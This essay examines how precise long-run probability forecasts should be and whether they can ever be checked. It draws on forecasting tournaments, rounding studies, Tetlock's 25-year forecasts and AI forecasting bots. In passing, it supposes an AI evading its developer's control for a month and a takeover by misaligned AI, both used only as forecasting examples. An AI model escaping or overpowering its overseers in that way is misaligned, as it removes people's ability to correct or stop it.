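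Soares expected to find some of his numbers inconsistent on reflection. Replacing them with labels wouldn't improve the calculation, because the inconsistencies would remain and be harder to find.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

These comparisons show that rounding discards differences between beliefs, but those differences might have been noise. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether they were in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using forecasts with known outcomes. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

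They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a verbal category and measured how much this worsened the Brier score on each question. They used four sets of categories: the seven terms in Directive 203, seven equal categories from earlier intelligence reports, three levels for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two categories for phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

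| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Loss with Directive 203's terms | Loss with seven equal categories | Loss with three | Loss with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

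Better forecasters lost more, as expected if the detail in their forecasts reflected real knowledge. But the largest percentages are misleading, because a few questions can dominate an average. If a forecaster gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two categories, multiplies the penalty by 625, to 0.0625. The superforecasters' median loss was 142% with two categories and 1.7% with Directive 203's terms.

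For most people, the loss from the official American terms was under 1%. This only weakly supports using numbers if everyone uses and reads the terms as defined. The case against labels is stronger when the wording is vaguer or readers misunderstand the official terms.

The study doesn't show that every percentage point matters. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into equal categories, the average superforecaster needed about 11 categories to avoid a detectable loss of accuracy. An hour's training in probability and working in a team raised that number, while education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting accuracy.

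Rounding sometimes improved accuracy for forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%. In this range, rounding to seven equal categories improved the median Brier score for all forecasters by 0.5%, although the average got worse. With logarithmic scoring, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, the median improved by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters were evidently overconfident at the extremes, and rounding made their forecasts more moderate. Superforecasters lost accuracy even in this range. Many long-run estimates are extreme, including Soares's 97% for Strong Utopia, so whether rounding would improve them depends on whether the people who made them are more like superforecasters or like everyone else.

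An earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), used 288 questions and compared forecasts made at different times before the outcome. The table gives median losses. The short-range rows leave out very easy forecasts, meaning those made within two weeks of the deadline that gave an event a 5% chance or less.

| Forecasters and time before the question closed | Loss with Directive 203's terms | Loss with three categories | Loss with two |
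|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, up to 29 days | 1.0% | 11.7% | 42.0% |
| Everyone, 83 days or more | 0.9% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| Superforecasters, up to 29 days | 5.8% | 312% | 757% |
| Superforecasters, 83 days or more | 1.3% | 21.0% | 62.7% |

Numerical detail in forecasts was still useful after three months, but usually much less so. The average forecast in the published study covered 76 days, while an estimate for 2100 covers more than 70 years. Friedman and colleagues say they can't use their data to describe forecasts over several years. If detail keeps losing value as forecasts extend further ahead, rounding an estimate for 2100 might lose almost nothing.

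The tournament also provided feedback. Its questions closed within months, so participants could see how earlier forecasts had turned out, and the organisers could identify the best forecasters. Participants could also look up how often similar elections or missile tests had gone one way or the other. Someone who estimates the chance of a mostly unconscious universe never finds out whether 90% should have been 70%. If their estimates contain useful detail, nobody can detect it or train them to produce more.

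The rounding study and the experiment with officials tested different things, though they seem to disagree about numbers. The rounding study measured how much information readers would lose if someone rounded estimates that people had already given as numbers. The experiment measured how well people chose an answer in each format, and discarded the finer detail before scoring. The results can both hold if weak forecasters are overconfident when they give numbers and strong forecasters add useful detail.

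### Four ways to write the same estimate

A writer can report how an estimate was made and how much it varies, instead of giving only a number or a word. For example, a forecaster might say 22% today, after ten minutes' thought, but usually give answers between 12% and 36%.

| Format | Example | What readers can do with it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | "22%" | Compare it, combine it with other estimates and score it | How much it varies |
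| Number with a range | "22%; my answers usually fall between 12% and 36%" | All of that, and ignore differences smaller than the variation | Whether all the answers are wrong in the same direction |
| Number with time spent | "22%, after ten minutes' thought" | All that a number alone allows, and judge whether asking again is worthwhile | How far more thought would move it |
| Label with its range | "Unlikely (20–45%)" | Check the outcomes of many such claims | Where in the range the belief lies, and how much it varies |

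The range in the last row is the official definition of a word, though it is easy to misread as the forecaster's uncertainty. It leaves out answers between 12% and 20%, which she sometimes gives, and includes answers between 36% and 45%, which she rarely gives. A reader who took the midpoint, 32.5%, would overstate her estimate by almost half. Printing the range helps readers understand the word, but printing "22%" would avoid the misreading.

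A number with a range is the most useful of the four if the writer explains what the range means. A range of "12% to 36%" shows readers how unstable her number is only if they know that it describes her answers on different days and not, for example, the values that thin evidence can't rule out. She can easily find this range by writing down her answer on several days without looking at the earlier ones.

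Saying how long she thought takes a forecaster even less effort, and it discourages readers from treating a quick guess as the result of a long study. But it is a poor substitute for a range, because someone can reach a stable answer in ten minutes or still be changing her mind after a year. Soares said that a few more minutes might change his figures, but not by how much, so his readers can't tell whether his 43% and 27% are really different. If he had added that another hour might double or halve the odds, they could have judged.

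Friedman and colleagues suggest adding numbers to ordinary language instead of replacing it. A phrase such as "about 22%, so unlikely but a real possibility" gives readers a figure to calculate with and shows how the writer wants them to interpret it. The words can also include a warning that the number alone would not.

Numbers are useful in a forecaster's private notes even if she publishes only a word. In an example from *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an analyst at 30% receives a weak piece of evidence and moves to 32%. Ten independent pieces of that strength would take her past 50%. If she recorded only "unlikely", she could easily dismiss each piece as too weak to change the word. She could also miss their combined effect if she made a fresh guess each day, because a two-point change would be lost in the daily variation of her guesses. She can avoid both mistakes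 by writing down the 30% and adjusting it as evidence arrives, even if it started as a rough guess.

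## Whether long-run estimates can be checked

Friedman and colleagues could measure how much accuracy forecasts lost when rounded because they knew the outcomes of all 380 of their questions. Most long-run estimates cannot be checked in time to improve the next ones, and for some it is hard to say what checking them would involve.

### Why ordinary scoring fails

Most of the people who make a forecast for 2100 will die before it can be checked. The funder Open Philanthropy reviewed historical long-range forecasts and found that imprecise wording often made them difficult to assess. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if, for example, a government agency has stopped measuring the quantity reliably.

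Extinction also happens at most once, so the outcome is weak evidence of who judged the risk well. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. If humanity survives, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by only 99.62 to 97, or about 1.03 to 1. Extinction from AI would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to check the forecasts.

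Forecasting human extinction honestly is a poor strategy for anyone who wants a good score. A person who gives extinction a probability of *q* receives a Brier penalty of *q*² if humanity survives, and nobody calculates her score if it dies out. Her best answer is therefore zero, whatever she believes. Some users of the forecasting site Metaculus have joked about giving low probabilities on such questions for this reason.

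Scoring an estimate of how good the future will be also requires an agreed measure of value. People who disagree about whether value has an upper limit could grade the same future very differently.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for models of catastrophic AI risk. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but an AI risk model is meant to help people avoid the events that would test it.

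Long-run estimates differ a great deal in how far these problems affect them.

| Estimate | When someone could check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress by 2030 | 2030 | Loosely worded questions |
| Loss of control of AI within three years (Christiano's 15%) | 2029 | A good outcome fits 15% and 1% almost equally well |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 2100 | Only survivors can keep score |
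| Whether other civilizations exist | At any time, or never | Failing to find them settles little |
| Whether a universe run by misaligned AI would be mostly unconscious | After a takeover | No accepted test for consciousness, and perhaps nobody to apply one |
| What aliens would do with a galaxy | Perhaps hundreds of millions of years from now | No agreed measure of value |

A result in 2030 can be evidence about the lower rows only with a further assumption, such as that people who foresaw AI's progress also understand its dangers. The 2022 tournament gave researchers a chance to test an assumption of this kind.

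### The tournament's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

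Both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

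The experts did better on all four, but the same advances in language models drove all four outcomes, so this is closer to one success than to four.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million by the superforecasters and 0.60 million by the experts. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so the AI experts' better forecasts may reflect a general optimism about their own field as much as an understanding of it.

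Participants easily outperformed educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on extinction deserved more trust, but it found correlations close to zero between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. A reader therefore can't use these results to choose between 3% and 0.38%. But the test was weak, since it used only 38 questions, many about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

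More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including those on global temperature, the use of nuclear weapons, spending on computer research and the share of people in work or looking for it. The institute can then test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction.

One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that there is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most mental tasks. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', while a no would be only 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts' (99% against 91%). The 2030 result could therefore discredit the low forecasts much more easily than the high ones.

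### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

A few researchers have waited decades to check long-run forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work led to the idea of superforecasters, collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

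Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

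The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" columns show the score for giving every case a probability equal to the share of cases that changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the base rate is a demanding standard.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Borders: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
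|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with time, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of this growth occurred because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which the comparison with the base rate allows for. Nuclear experts had about two-thirds less error than the base rate at ten years, and still had half as much error as the base rate at 25. Border experts had about a third less error than the base rate at ten years but only about an eighth less at 25, and they were never better than the other forecasters.

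The nuclear experts did well without giving every country a high probability. On average, they gave 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on better-understood principles than breaking up a country does.

Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the experts' success rests on very few events. Forecasters also spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in multiples of 10%, which led them to answer zero 65% of the time. The study is good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but much weaker evidence that people can forecast superintelligence, which has no history comparable to that of earlier nuclear programmes.

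In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period | Nuclear experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts scored better over the first 25 years because no such attack happened. If one had happened in the first ten years, they would have scored worse than the other group. Even a reader who trusts their record learns little about the rest of the century, because the two groups' later forecasts are almost identical.

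The experts' averages were 11% for nuclear war within 25 years and 29% within 50. These imply that if the first 25 years passed without nuclear war, the risk over the next 25 would be about 20%, since (29 − 11)/(100 − 11) is 0.20. That is nearly double the risk for the first 25 years, so their 50-year forecast depends on a belief that the danger will grow, which wasn't tested by their success up to 2022.

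### Predicting one another's answers

When researchers can't wait for an outcome, they can score forecasts against the judgement of other skilled people. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other forecasters to look for the truth, she has reason to look for it too, because that should help her predict their median.

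But forecasters could also agree on a less careful answer. In one example by Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. They would win the same prize in each case, and nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always models carefully, and expect careful modelling to lead everyone to the same answer, then 500 million is their only sensible choice.

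The prize can still pull people away from what they believe. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right with weight α and about matching the group with weight π, and that she wants to minimise the squared distance from each. Her best answer is

(α × her own estimate + π × the answer she expects from the group) / (α + π).

If a forecaster believes a risk is 10%, expects the group to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should say (10% + 3 × 2%)/4, or 4%. Karger and colleagues get honest answers from this model by assuming everyone's information is unbiased, so she expects the group to agree with her.

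The researchers tested the method on questions with known answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast quantities such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases for the end of the month. Some were offered prizes for accuracy, measured by Brier score, others were offered prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest had no incentive for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

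When a question has relevant data, people trying to match a panel's estimates can look up the same data as the panel. For extinction, they may find little except published medians, and a group that copied those would get excellent scores.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the 2022 tournament, which scored its long-range questions this way, the experts and superforecasters who better predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Better judges may see less danger, or the pattern may reflect how the estimates were distributed. Most participants gave low estimates and a few gave very high ones, so participants who assumed others thought as they did would have predicted the median well only if their own estimates were low.

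### Finding earlier signs

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change a forecaster's long-run estimate. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this on the debate about AI risk by asking experts to build simple networks of such events, joined by conditional probabilities. They found that the resulting questions for 2030 were on average about nine times as informative about extinction from AI as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, judging by superforecasters' conditional estimates.

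To build a tree, a forecaster starts with a long-run estimate, say a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She lists events that could happen by 2030, estimates the chance of each, and says what her long-run estimate would be if the event happened and if it didn't. These figures are invented.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Average squared change |
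|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI evades its developer's control for a month | 20% | 26% | 6% | 64 |
| An AI carries out a cyberattack that blacks out a whole country | 5% | 29% | 9% | 19 |

Both rows average to 10%, as they should. The blackout would raise her estimate further, but it is so unlikely that she expects to learn less from asking about it. The last column, in squared percentage points, is 0.2 × 16² + 0.8 × 4² = 64 for the escape and 0.05 × 19² + 0.95 × 1² = 19 for the blackout. A tournament with room for one question should include the one about the escape.

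In 2030 the organisers could score her 20% and see whether she moved to 26% or 6% as promised, but they couldn't check whether 26% was the right estimate. If everyone who helps build the tree shares a mistaken theory of how AI becomes dangerous, they will choose events that matter under that theory and then revise their estimates together. A tree can therefore reward people for sharing a theory as well as for being right.

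The tree also doesn't show what causes what. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who expects more COVID-19 deaths if a government requires masks, because governments require them when deaths are rising. Similarly, someone might raise her estimate of AI risk after hearing about a strict treaty, because she thinks only frightened governments would sign one. That wouldn't mean she thinks the treaty is harmful.

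Experiments can check some of the steps in the reasoning behind a long-run estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's assumptions with the results of trials that measure how much better novice hackers perform with access to an AI model. Such trials can correct one number in a model of AI misuse, but they don't test the steps from a more capable hacker to a catastrophe.

### Forecasting what people will believe

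People can also forecast a later estimate instead of the event. In 2026, the LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5%. Suppose the institute asks a forecaster what that median will be in 2031. If she gives a 30% chance that it will be 12% and a 70% chance that it will be 2%, her average forecast is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2%, or 5%. The institute can score her forecast in 2031, then ask people to forecast the median for 2036, and so on. About fifteen of these steps would reach 2100.

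This method relies on the rule that a consistent person expects her later estimates to average out to her present one. That rule applies to a panel only if she expects the panel to learn from evidence as she would. If she thinks the risk is 10% but expects the panel to keep saying 5%, she will get the best score by saying 5%. Each later panel could have the same reason to repeat 5%, and the number would not be compared with the actual outcome, catastrophe or survival, until the final step.

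Extinction is a problem here too, because only survivors can answer in 2031. Suppose a person gives human extinction by 2100 a 10% chance, including a 4% chance that it happens before 2031. If humanity survives until then, 6 points of risk remain out of 96, so she should expect the survivors to put the risk at about 6.3% even if nobody learns anything else. The organisers could correct for this by counting extinction as a final answer of 100%, but if extinction happened, they could not penalise anyone who had forecast too low.

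### Short-run skill and long-run judgement

AI systems have recently become about as good as skilled people at forecasting short-run questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, in a Metaculus contest that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

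The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026, though it had to extrapolate from answers superforecasters gave in 2024.

These results don't show whether people or bots have better judgement about 2100. The models on the institute's dashboard give a higher chance of an AI catastrophe than the LEAP experts do, and a tie on questions about the next few months gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Superforecasters' known advantage also covers a short period, and nobody knows whether it extends to forecasts 70 years ahead. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study, led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could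 60 days ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues argue that track records should still be given some weight, because ignoring them completely would mean being certain that an abrupt change had made past skill worthless. This is a fair point about forecasts of ordinary politics. But people can often do well on short-run questions by expecting little to change, which is why the no-change rule did so well in the tournament. A forecaster who always expects little to change could have an excellent record until superintelligence arrives.

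Bots might eventually provide better evidence about long horizons. Developers can already test a bot on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1998, ask it thousands of questions about the following 25 years, and score the answers the same day. They would need to keep later text out of the training data and avoid favouring questions about events that are now famous. They could then compare the model's accuracy on one-year and 25-year forecasts, using far more questions than Tetlock had.
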